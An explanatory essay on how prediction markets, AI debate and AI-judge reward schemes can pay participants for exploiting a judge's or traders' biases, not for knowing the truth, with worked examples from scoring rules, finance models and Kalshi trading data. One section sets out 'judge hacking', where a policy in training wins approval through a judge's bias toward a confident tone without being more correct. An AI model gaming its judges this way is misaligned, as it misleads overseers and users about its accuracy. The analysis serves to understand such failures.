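# When markets, debates and panels of AI judges reward exploiting bias instead of knowing the truth

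## What does it mean to be paid for modelling bias rather than knowing the truth?

An aggregation mechanism combines the bets, arguments or judgments of several participants into one answer. Prediction markets, debates between AI systems and panels of AI judges are examples. Their designers offer a reward, which may be money or a number that a training algorithm maximises, and hope that participants will produce an accurate answer by pursuing it, even if they are not public-spirited. If this works, the mechanism is truth-tracking, meaning that its answer moves towards the correct one as the participants learn more.

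It is reasonable to hope that a reward will encourage participants to learn the truth when it goes to whoever is right. But often it goes to whoever a person or model judges to be right. A participant can then earn it either by learning about the question or by learning what mistakes that person or model makes.

### A market, a debate and a training run

People on a prediction market trade event contracts, which *Prediction Markets* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines as contracts with a binary payoff that depends on whether a specific event occurs. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 60 cents, someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to make 10 cents by buying it, while someone who puts the chance at 50% expects to make 10 cents by selling it. Purchases push the price up and sales push it down, and observers read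 the price where it settles, say 64 cents, as a probability of about 64%. Trading on markets registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US derivatives regulator, came to more than $25 billion in 2025, according to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, having been told, for example, to choose the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to maximise its chance of winning. The judge need not be an expert. Irving and colleagues compare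 the judge to an amateur Go player watching two professionals, who cannot evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end and guess which of them is the better player.

Developers also train AI models on judgments of single responses, with no opponent. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) outlines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses to the same prompt and developers fit a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The model being trained, called the policy, then writes new responses, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to make responses that the reward model scores highly more likely. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback replaces the people with a language model, usually guided by written principles. That model's preferences can be used to train a reward model in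 the same way, or it can score the policy's responses directly. A developer can also show each response to a panel of AI judges and reward the policy according to their average score or majority vote.

In all these settings, a judge is the person or model whose verdict decides who gets the reward. A reward model is therefore a judge, and it can judge debates too. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues propose letting a model trained to predict human verdicts decide most debates.

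### Settlement

Each mechanism needs a step, called settlement, that determines what participants receive. Settlement can depend on an observed outcome or on somebody's opinion. A contract on tomorrow's rainfall at an airport, for example, settles on the reading of a rain gauge, which doesn't depend on who the traders are or how well they argue.

Most real contracts need somebody to report what happened. Polymarket, a cryptocurrency prediction market, specifies a source for each market's outcome and a way to handle ambiguous cases. After settlement, each winning token is worth $1 and each losing token is worth nothing. According to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle* page, a user first proposes an outcome and posts a $750 bond. If nobody objects, the proposal stands and the proposer gets the bond back with a $2 reward. If somebody objects, participants in UMA, the outside service that handles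 these settlements, vote on the result, and a proposer who loses the vote loses the bond. So a contract that would ordinarily settle on a plain fact can settle on the voters' opinion if somebody disputes the proposal.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how much money can depend on the difference. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, while the Polymarket contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The announcement was public, but anonymous token holders had to decide whether it met that requirement, and nine of them controlled half the voting power. From then on, a trader who understood how those nine vote plausibly had a better edge than one who understood Iranian politics.

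In these debates and training runs, opinion decides the outcome from the start. Developers use these methods largely for questions whose answers they can't measure directly. One exception is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues point out that it amounts to a debater whose judge is the rules of Go, which decide the winner as objectively as a rain gauge measures rainfall.

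### Error and bias

Bias here means an error by a judge or trader that leans in a predictable direction, so that someone who knows about it can profit from it. Suppose one teacher adds or subtracts five marks at random when grading essays, and another adds five marks to every essay longer than a thousand words. Both are off by five marks on any long essay, but students can exploit only the second teacher's error, by writing longer essays once they notice the habit.

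Random error also tends to average out over many cases, because marks that are too high offset marks that are too low. Averaging doesn't remove a habit of over-marking long essays. The same is true of a model that learns from human answers. Irving and colleagues remark that such a model cannot go beyond its training data except by removing unsystematic errors. It averages out the random variation in people's answers, but nothing in its training pushes it to correct a bias that most of those people share.

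Random error is still harmful, because a careless judge weakens the link between being right and being rewarded, and so weakens the incentive to be right. But participants can't predict random error, so they can't increase their reward by studying it instead of the question.

Most of the biases that matter for judging text are familiar from ordinary life. Liu and colleagues define verbosity bias as favouring longer responses whether or not the extra content improves them, anchoring bias as being swayed by whatever information came first, and pro-jargon bias as mistaking technical or professional-sounding language for expertise even when it adds no substance. They note that AI judges also respond to presentation, and that only some of the judges' biases resemble human ones.

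### How to pay for an honest forecast

Weather forecasting had this problem long before language models existed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster may be drawn into "playing the system" because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. He proposed a better score to address this.

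A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The obvious formula pays the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever then happened. Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) shows with a short calculation that this formula can reward exaggeration. Suppose she believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports those numbers, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sun, her expected payment rises to 0.70, because she gets 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise.

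A scoring rule is proper if no report gives the forecaster a higher expected score than her true belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if every other report gives her a lower expected score. The usual example is the quadratic score, which is derived from Brier's. For a yes-or-no question, *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses the version 1 − (y − q)², where q is the probability the forecaster reports and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

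Now let p be what she really believes. She expects to receive 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p, and 1 − q² with probability 1 − p. Her expected score is therefore

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The report q appears only in the last term, which penalises the distance between her report and her belief. The penalty is zero only when q = p. If she believes 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected score of 0.79, while reporting 1 gives 0.70 and reporting 0.5 gives 0.75. The argument assumes that she cares about her average score and has no other stake, such as a side bet or an employer who likes bold predictions.

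The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also covers, is a prediction market design built on such a rule. Traders announce probabilities one after another, and each receives her score minus the score of the trader before her. If the previous announcement was r and a trader with belief p moves it to q, her expected profit is (r − p)² − (q − p)². She therefore expects to gain if she moves the probability closer to her belief and to lose if she moves it further away.

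### Whose errors pay

That formula shows why exploiting other people's bias can be a public service. Suppose traders who are fond of long shots have pushed the market's forecast to 0.20 for an event whose real chance is 0.10. Another trader knows about this habit and moves the forecast down to 0.10. With the quadratic score she expects to gain 0.01, and the published forecast is now right. She may know little about the event except that crowds overrate events of its type, but that doesn't matter, because an observed outcome will settle the contract. Her model of other people's errors therefore earns money only to the extent that it moves the forecast closer to the true chance.

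Suppose next that a judge's verdict settles the same contract. The algebra does not change, but p now stands for the probability that the judge will say yes. The quadratic score is still strictly proper, so it rewards an honest forecast of the verdict. If the judge leans towards yes on questions of this kind, traders profit by pushing the price up, away from the truth. A better-informed trader won't push it back, because she would expect to lose money. Participants can profit by correcting each other's errors, since whoever was wrong bears the loss, but if they profit from the errors of whoever decides the payoff, those errors remain in the result.

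The distinction can be less clear in real markets. A trader who plans to sell before settlement gets whatever the next buyer pays, so other traders' opinions determine her payoff. John Maynard Keynes compared this situation to a newspaper beauty contest.

### What a judge's bias is worth

How much a biased judge distorts the incentive depends on how well the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones. In an invented example, a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. A stylistic feature, such as a confident tone, adds 9 percentage points to each figure, raising them to 89% and 59%.

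If an AI system answers 60% of questions correctly and doesn't use the confident tone, the judge accepts 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of its answers. Raising its accuracy to 70% increases acceptance to 71%, while adopting the tone with no change in accuracy increases it to 77%. To reach 77% without the tone, the system's accuracy would have to rise by 30 points, to 90%. If the system were already right 80% of the time, no improvement in accuracy could match the effect of the tone, because even perfect accuracy would add only 6 points of acceptance.

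The feature's value in points of accuracy is what it adds divided by the gap between the judge's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. Here, 9 points divided by 0.30 gives 30. A sharper judge, who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, has a gap of 80 points, so the same feature is worth about 11 points of accuracy. Random error, such as ordinary carelessness, narrows the gap and so raises the value of a bias even if the bias stays the same size. If an observed outcome replaced the judge, 10 points of accuracy would add 10 points of reward and the tone would add nothing.

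The first judge would also distort a forecast. Suppose a forecaster earns the quadratic score, calculated from this judge's verdict instead of the actual outcome, and she thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true. The chance that the judge accepts the claim is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%, so her best report is 56%. Reporting her true belief of 20% would lower her expected score by 0.36², or about 0.13. If the claim is made in a confident tone, her best report rises to 65%.

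Whether participants will exploit the feature depends on how hard that is compared with becoming more accurate. Gaining thirty points of accuracy on hard questions might take years of research or be impossible, while a confident tone takes a few words. A policy in training can come to exploit the feature without understanding this difference. If responses in a confident tone score higher, the learning algorithm makes them more frequent, and the policy wins approval through the judge's systematic errors without being more correct, which is what judge hacking means.

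## When do traders gain by predicting each other instead of the outcome?

A trader who holds an event contract until settlement can ignore other traders' opinions, while one who plans to sell earlier has to predict them. Keynes drew this distinction for shares, which never settle, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He wrote that it isn't sensible for an investor to pay 25 for a share she believes is worth 30 if she expects the market to price it at 20 in three months. She may be right about its value and still lose money if she has to sell before the market agrees with her.

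Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. A reader does better by guessing which faces the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too, than by picking the faces she likes best. The game doesn't depend on naive players. Keynes also likened it to musical chairs, which people play with enthusiasm even though they know that somebody will end up without a seat.

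The economist Richard Thaler twice ran a numerical version in the *Financial Times*, which he describes in Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'*. Entrants guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average guess. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of everyone else, the only stable answer is zero. The average guess was 18.9 in 1997 and 17.3 in 2015, so the winning guesses were 13 and 12. Entrants who worked out and submitted the answer of zero lost to those who judged how far the others would reason.

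Keynes accepted that patient investors exist and that it matters a great deal whether they predominate, but he thought several things made it hard for them to profit at the expense of such players in the long run. Estimating a company's earnings over many years is harder than guessing the market's mood next month. An investor who ignores short-term price movements needs money in reserve and can't borrow much. If she manages other people's money, a committee will call her rash while she waits. An event contract makes patience easier because she usually knows roughly when it will settle.

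### How matching others crowds out private knowledge

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built a model of the beauty contest that can be solved exactly. A very large group of people each choose a number. Each person loses more the further her number is from the true value, and also loses more the further it is from other people's numbers. A constant r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second loss matters. Her best choice is

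(1 − r) × her estimate of the truth + r × her estimate of the average choice.

Everyone sees the same public signal, such as a published statistic, and each person also sees a private signal of her own. Each signal equals the truth plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. The public signal has precision a, and each private signal has precision b. Somebody who cared only about the truth would give her private signal a weight of b/(a + b) and the public signal a weight of a/(a + b).

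Now suppose everyone gives the private signal some weight k. In a large group the private errors cancel out, so the average choice is k times the truth plus (1 − k) times the public signal. A person trying to predict that average is unsure about the truth but knows the public signal exactly, so the wish to match others pulls her towards it. Putting this average into the rule for her best choice, and requiring that she end up using the same k as everyone else, gives

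k = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r)).

If both signals have a precision of 1, the private signal gets a weight of 1/2 when r is 0, 1/3 when r is 0.5 and 1/6 when r is 0.8.

Suppose the true value is 60 and the public signal is 70. The private signals average 60, so the group as a whole has enough information to find the exact answer. Yet its average choice is 65 when r is 0, and about 68.3 when r is 0.8. An analyst who knew the public signal and r could work backwards to 60, but someone who takes the 68.3 at face value gets most of the public signal's error. This happens even though everyone in the model reasons correctly. The public signal's error survives averaging because everyone shares it, as a bias would, though it isn't a bias in the sense used earlier because it wasn't predictable beforehand. Morris and Shin also point out that if private information counts for less, people have less reason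 to acquire it.

Their paper drew more attention for a different result, that a more precise public signal can leave people's choices further from the truth. Svensson, in *The Social Value of Public Information*, replied that this happens only in very special circumstances. The model supports this, since a more precise public signal does harm only if r is above one half and each private signal is more than eight times as precise as the public one. But that argument is about whether to publish information and doesn't affect the formula for k, which gives too little weight to private signals whenever r is above 0.

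The result depends on people wanting their choices to be close to each other's. Morris and Shin show that if people gain by being different, they give too much weight to their private signals. Financial markets can contain both motives, because a trader who buys what everyone else is buying pays a higher price.

### When a claim changes hands several times

An event contract eventually pays according to the outcome, so the last buyer pays what she thinks the contract is worth. The buyer before her pays what he thinks she will pay, and so on. If all of them had the same information, the earlier buyers would also pay what they think the contract is worth, because what a person expects to believe tomorrow equals what she believes today.

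*Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* (Allen, Morris and Shin, 2006) shows that the law of iterated expectations fails for average expectations when traders have different information. In its model, an asset pays its true value at a fixed final date, and each trader buys in one period and must sell in the next. Apart from an adjustment for risk, today's price is traders' average expectation of tomorrow's price, which is itself an average expectation.

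Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth 80, public information points to 50, and public and private signals are equally precise. In the last round of trading, the average trader estimates the value at 65, halfway between the two. In the round before, traders need to predict that average estimate. The average trader thinks the value is 65, so she expects the others' estimates to average 57.5, halfway between 65 and 50. One round earlier, the figure is 53.75. The weight on the true value halves with each earlier round, even though traders' own estimates of the value average 65 in all three.

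These figures leave out what traders can learn from past prices. Allen and colleagues show that such learning weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Until the last round, the price is on average further from the truth than the traders' own average estimate, and it moves slowly towards the truth as the final date approaches. If traders didn't mind risk, prices would reflect everything they know. The more averse to risk they are, the more cautiously they trade, so prices reflect less of what they know and the gap is larger.

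The extra weight on public information depends on traders having short horizons. It disappears from the first round of a two-round version in which the same traders stay until the end and prices are too noisy to learn from. Allen and colleagues also cite simulations by other economists in which short-lived and long-lived traders did not differ very much, so the theory predicts the direction of the error more reliably than its size.

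### When the true value may never appear

Some companies run internal markets in which employees trade on ideas, such as proposed products. A company can't observe the profits of a product it never launches, so it may reward employees according to the market's closing prices. *Modeling Idea Markets* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2010) adapts Morris and Shin's model to this problem. Each of n people submits a forecast. With probability v, the organiser learns the true value and pays people for being close to it. Otherwise, she pays them for being close to the average forecast, so the participants' own opinion determines the payoff, as a judge's verdict would.

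In a large group, v takes the place of 1 − r in Morris and Shin's formula. If the organiser never learns the truth, forecasters in this model ignore their private signals, so the average forecast depends only on the public signal, however many people take part.

If she sometimes learns it, adding people has two opposite effects. Private errors cancel out better in a larger group, but each forecaster also has more reason to second-guess the others, because their share of the average grows from nothing when she forecasts alone to most of it in a group of ten. The table shows the precision of the average forecast, calculated with the formula of Marinovic and colleagues for signals that each have a precision of 1.

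| Chance that the true value is observed | One forecaster | Ten forecasters | Very many forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 3.64 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.23 | 1.21 |

When the organiser observes the truth only one time in ten, a single forecaster is more informative than a crowd. With these signals, adding people eventually makes the crowd less informative whenever the chance of observing the truth is below about 56%. Even in the top row, averaging wastes information. A simple average of ten people's forecasts counts the public signal ten times, whereas pooling their signals properly would give a precision of 11.

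The model replaces trading with a simple reward for forecasts. Marinovic and colleagues expect different results in markets where traders can move prices and therefore gain by differing from one another. The model also represents the crudest way to pay people for agreeing with their peers, and an organiser could use something other than the plain average.

### Why informed traders may leave a wrong price alone

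The traders in these models don't know the true value. But even a trader who does know it might not sell enough to bring down a price that is clearly too high. Economists call someone who trades against a wrong price an arbitrageur, and they have found several reasons why she might hold back.

*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) argues that badly informed traders create risk because their beliefs are unpredictable. An arbitrageur who bets against their optimism may have to close her position at a loss if they become even more optimistic. This risk exists even if nothing about the asset is uncertain. It makes her bet less, though still in the right direction.

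An informed trader may even bet in the wrong direction. In *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990), the same four economists consider a market where some people buy because prices have risen. An informed trader can profit by buying early, which pushes the price up and attracts those buyers, and then selling to them. Adding informed traders to such a market can make its prices less accurate.

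*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that a bubble can last even when informed traders don't mind risk and together have enough money to end it. In the paper's model, enthusiastic investors keep an asset's price growing quickly after its true value has stopped growing as fast. Informed traders discover this one after another, and none of them knows how many others already know. The price collapses once a certain share of them have sold or the bubble reaches some maximum size.

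Each informed trader compares what she gains by holding the asset with what she would lose in a crash. Suppose the price grows 2 percentage points a month faster than a safe investment, and a crash would cut the price by 40%. Holding for another month is worthwhile if the chance of a crash in that month is below about 5%, which is 2 divided by 40. She already knows the asset is overpriced, but to estimate the chance of a crash, she has to predict when the other informed traders will sell.

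If the informed traders had all discovered at the same moment that the asset was overpriced, each would try to sell just before the others, and the bubble would collapse at once. This doesn't happen because they are unsure who else knows. Abreu and Brunnermeier find that if the discoveries are spread out enough, their selling never ends the bubble, which continues until it reaches its maximum size. A news event can end it sooner, even if the news is unimportant, by giving everyone a common moment to sell.

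The technology bubble that peaked in March 2000 fits this account fairly well. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) examined the quarterly shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000. It defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. At the peak, these stocks made up 31% of the funds' shareholdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. Judging by their returns, the funds hadn't offset this exposure by betting against technology stocks elsewhere.

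The managers also seem to have timed their sales skillfully, as they tended to reduce their holdings of individual technology stocks before those stocks fell. A portfolio copying their technology holdings beat comparable stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, while their other holdings showed no such advantage. The study shows that the funds weren't trying to correct the bubble, but it doesn't show that they caused it. Brunnermeier and Nagel call their evidence mainly descriptive, and the funds held only about 0.3% of all shares.

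Professional investors could do badly whether they rode the bubble or avoided it. Tiger Management, which had avoided technology stocks, closed before the crash. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's largest fund, held them too long and resigned in April 2000. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote him as saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found that institutions sold heavily from March 2000 while individuals, especially clients of discount brokers, bought faster.

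Bubbles are more limited in event contracts because the price can't exceed $1 and traders usually know when the contract will settle, so they can reason backwards from that date. A trader might still buy an overpriced contract for a few days because she expects others to push the price higher, but someone has to hold it at settlement and bear the loss.

### Bluffing in a market run by a scoring rule

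Hanson's market scoring rule removes the need for a buyer by paying each trader her score minus the previous trader's. With the quadratic score, she expects to earn the amount by which she reduces the squared distance between the forecast and her belief. If she trades only once, later traders' beliefs can't affect her payment. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019) write in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* that the rule rewards honesty from traders who are risk-neutral (they care about their average profit) and "myopic" (they ignore any later trades).

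A trader who plans to trade again may earn more by misleading the others first and being paid to correct the forecast later. Di and colleagues credit this point to Dimitrov and Sami (2008) and to Chen and others (2010).

In an invented example, a product needs two components. Alice knows whether hers is ready, and Bob knows whether his is. Each component has a 50% chance of being ready, independently of the other. The chance of launching on time is 90% if both are ready, 30% if one is and 10% if neither is. The market opens at the average, 40%. Alice trades first, then Bob, then Alice again.

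Alice's component is ready, so she believes the chance is 60%. If she reports 60%, she expects to earn 0.2² = 0.04. Bob then correctly moves the forecast to 90% or 30%, leaving her nothing to add.

Suppose she pretends instead that her component isn't ready and moves the forecast to 20%. She expects to lose 0.4² − 0.2² = 0.12 on this trade. Bob believes her, so he moves the forecast to 30% if his component is ready, when the true chance is 90%, and to 10% if it isn't, when the true chance is 30%. Alice can infer from his move whether his component is ready, so she corrects the forecast and earns 0.6² = 0.36 or 0.2² = 0.04, an average of 0.20. Her expected total is 0.08, twice what she would have earned by trading honestly.

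The extra 0.04 comes from Bob, whose expected profit falls from 0.09 to 0.05. The market's sponsor pays the same total in both cases, because each trader's score is deducted from the next trader's, so the total depends only on the opening and final forecasts. The final forecast is also right both times, but anyone who consulted the market before Alice's second trade would have been badly misled.

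Honest trading is an equilibrium if no trader can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest and believe each other. In this example it isn't an equilibrium, because Alice can gain by misleading Bob. Bob could protect himself by distrusting her forecasts, but then he would also learn less from her honest ones.

The example works because the two pieces of information complement each other. Alice's component matters much more if Bob's is ready, so her knowledge is worth more after she has learned his. The result changes if they have overlapping evidence about the same fact. Suppose each has run a separate test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, on a question that starts at 50%. If Alice's result is yes, an honest forecast of 80% earns her 0.09. If she pretends the result was no, she loses about 0.08 overall, even after she corrects the forecast. Waiting until Bob has traded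 earns her only about 0.04, because his trade will already have revealed much of what her result could add.

A trader who will trade again has reason to be honest when others are likely to reveal what she knows, but has reason to hide it when their information would make hers more valuable. A market's sponsor can remove this reason to hide information by letting each person trade only once, provided nobody can open another account.

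Honesty also requires that traders have nothing to gain outside the market. Di and colleagues study two employees who forecast whether their own project will succeed and choose how hard to work on it. When hard work brings a net loss or a net gain within a suitable range, they work as hard as they would without the market and forecast honestly. When they are indifferent to how hard they work, they may change their effort and forecast dishonestly, because a trader who has bet on failure can help to bring it about.

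## Who makes money in prediction markets, and what are they paid for?

In a market run by Hanson's scoring rule, a sponsor pays traders for improving the forecast. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two main prediction markets, traders bet against each other instead, so apart from fees and small rewards, one trader's profit is another's loss. Several groups of economists have studied the trading records of both exchanges to find out who wins. A winner may know more about elections or inflation than other people, or may know how other people misjudge them, and it is hard to tell which from the records.

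### Makers and takers

Both exchanges run an order book, a public list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Whoever posts an offer and waits is the maker, and whoever accepts an existing offer is the taker. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, a US exchange that the CFTC licensed in 2020. On 7 May 2025, traders could bet on whether consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28 cents. The 4-cent gap between the prices for buying and selling Yes is the spread.

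A trader who wanted Yes could buy it immediately for 32 cents. She could instead offer to buy it at 30 cents, which would save her 2 cents if someone accepted but leave her without the contract if nobody did. A maker could also post offers on both sides, to buy Yes at 28 cents and to sell it at 32. If takers accepted both, she would earn 4 cents whatever happened to inflation. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) warned in an earlier version of their paper that this strategy is risky, because takers may accept only one of her offers before the price moves against her.

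### Trading with somebody who knows more

That is most likely to happen when the taker knows something the maker doesn't. The maker's risk of trading with someone better informed is called adverse selection, and its standard models come from Glosten and Milgrom (1985) and Kyle (1985).

A small example shows the reasoning of the first model. An event has a 50% chance of happening. One taker in five already knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. Suppose a maker offers Yes at 60 cents and five people buy. Four of them know nothing, and she expects to make 10 cents from each, or 40 cents in all. The fifth bought because the event is going to happen, so she must pay out $1 and loses 40 cents, which leaves her breaking even. By the same reasoning, she can pay no more than 40 cents to buy Yes, so the spread is 20 cents wide even though nobody without inside knowledge has reason to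 doubt the 50%. The uninformed takers fund the informed taker's profit through the spread.

The maker's price of 60 cents is also the correct estimate of the event's probability once somebody has asked to buy. Her prices therefore reflect some of what the informed taker knows, even though she can't tell which buyer is informed. In Kyle's model, too, the maker sees only the total of everyone's orders and raises the price as net buying grows. Economists use the size of that price response, known as Kyle's lambda, as a sign of informed trading.

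Kalshi's spreads are too narrow to protect makers in this way. According to Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, the price a taker pays is on average about 3 cents from the middle of the spread. On a 50-cent contract, that covers the maker's losses only if no more than about 6% of takers are informed. Makers in share markets can offer narrow spreads because they usually trade out of a bad position after losing a few cents. A maker in event contracts usually keeps her position until settlement, so an informed taker costs her the full difference between the price and $1 or zero.

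### Earning from orders that lean one way

A maker can survive with hardly any spread if uninformed takers make a predictable mistake. Suppose Yes trades at 50 cents, but similar contracts at this price pay out only 40% of the time. A maker sells one Yes contract at 50 cents and waits for the outcome. The maker expects to gain 10 cents if the buyer is uninformed, but loses 50 cents if the buyer knows that the event will happen. The maker therefore breaks even with one informed buyer for every five uninformed ones, and profits if there are fewer informed buyers.

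She needs no opinion about the particular event. If she sold a hundred such contracts, she couldn't say which forty would pay out. Her 40% is a better forecast than the market's 50%, but she got it by studying buyers rather than events, like the trader who corrected a forecast because she knew that crowds overrate long shots.

The two trades affect the price differently, though. Under a scoring rule, that trader could move the forecast to her own estimate in one step. In an order book, a maker who sells at 50 cents fills one buyer's order, and the price can stay at 50 cents for as long as optimistic buyers keep arriving. Her offers stop the price from going higher, but she can collect the 10 cents on each sale without bringing the price down to 40.

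The numbers in this example are realistic. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of more than 35,000 Kalshi markets on whether someone would say a particular word or phrase. In those markets, Yes bets with an implied chance of 50% paid out only about 40% of the time.

### Returns on cheap and expensive contracts

Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices from Kalshi's opening in 2021 to April 2025, counting both sides of 46,282 contracts. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets open for less than a day. Prices predicted outcomes fairly well but showed a clear favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes cost more than their chances justify. On average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made small profits.

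A small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss on a low-priced contract. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 2 cents on average, which is 40% of what they paid. The traders on the other side pay 95 cents and gain the same 2 cents, a return of about 2%. This is why the average contract in the data lost about 20% before fees, even though every cent one trader lost went to another.

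Makers did better than takers. The contracts they bought returned an average of −9.64%, compared with −31.46% for those takers bought, after a fee that Kalshi charged only to takers in this period. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more averaged a 2.6% return. These averages count a 5-cent contract as heavily as a 95-cent one, so makers as a group didn't necessarily lose money.

Makers' higher returns don't have to come from inside information. Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the returns with a model in which nobody has any. Traders hold different beliefs about an event, and each chooses whether to accept an offer or post one. Those with the most extreme beliefs accept, because they think the contract is a bargain even at the posted price and don't want to miss it. More moderate traders post offers and wait. Takers lose more because extreme beliefs are further from the truth on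 average, and because takers pay the spread and the fee.

Even makers lost money on cheap contracts, which disagreement alone doesn't explain. If beliefs were right on average, makers in the model would profit at every price, and most on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore add a bias that moves the average belief 9% of the way from the true chance towards one half, so the average trader puts the chance of a 10% event at 13.6%. With this bias and moderate disagreement, the model fits the returns of both makers and takers well. The size of the bias is fairly well determined, at 6% to 12% in the best-fitting versions, but many combinations of the other settings work about equally well.

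If makers reliably profit from buying expensive contracts, other traders should bid up the price until the profit disappears. Bürgi and colleagues suggest three reasons why this hadn't happened. Even the busiest tenth of contracts averaged only about $526,000 of trading, too little to interest most professional investors. Returns also varied widely, averaging 2.6% with a standard deviation of 33%. And perhaps nobody had noticed the pattern. The bias was about equally strong in all but the smallest markets, which counts against the idea that trading volume alone removes it. However, it looked weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

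### Who pays for the insiders?

Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades up to March 2026. They compared markets about a single company or person with markets about broad quantities such as inflation, share indexes and the price of Bitcoin. A few people know in advance whether a celebrity will attend the Super Bowl, but nobody knows where a share index will close tomorrow. Consistent with this, orders moved prices more in single-name markets, and most of the movement lasted.

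Before fees, makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets and 0.82 cents in broad ones. The standard theory implies the opposite, that makers should do badly in single-name markets or leave them. They won on 63.4% of single-name contracts, often enough to come out ahead even though their average loss of about 23 cents was larger than their average gain of 16 cents.

They won so often because takers overpaid for Yes. Contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents paid out 37% of the time, and the typical single-name market priced Yes 4.5 percentage points too high, compared with 0.2 points in the broad markets. Takers in single-name markets also chose Yes for 61% of the contracts they bought, while markets that settled Yes made up only 32.5% of contracts. That difference is weak evidence by itself, since Yes can be a good purchase at 20 cents even if it usually loses.

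The table shows what makers in single-name markets gained from or lost to each group of takers, as Bartlett and O'Hara calculate it.

| How the market settled | From takers who bought Yes | From takers who bought No | Makers' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | +$18.22 million | −$11.97 million | +$6.25 million |
| Yes | −$8.31 million | +$6.65 million | −$1.66 million |

The two losses overstate what informed trading cost makers, because they include everything makers paid to takers who turned out to be right, even those who were just lucky. Makers still finished about $4.6 million ahead.

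One example is a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a university fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. Makers lost money to these traders at first, but so many other people bought Yes that makers ended with a profit of $29,274, or 3.3 cents per contract.

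Informed traders did better in a market on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings call. Three minutes into the call, one of the company's chief executives said "Warner Brothers", and the price of Yes jumped. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase, and traders who realised this bought No heavily over the next 40 minutes. Makers lost $85,407 during the call. Everybody had heard the same words, so the winners' advantage was understanding how the contract would settle.

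Anyone who noticed that Yes was too expensive could have sold it in every single-name market. Bartlett and O'Hara calculate that makers' sales of Yes alone earned $9.91 million, more than twice the profit from all their trades. But profits from those sales varied over three times as much from market to market as profits from all trades, and the worst fifth of markets all settled Yes. Some buyers in those markets may have known that the event would happen. Makers protect themselves by also buying Yes from people who bet on No, which makes money in those same markets. This makes their profit smaller but steadier, and they push the price down less than someone who only sold Yes would.

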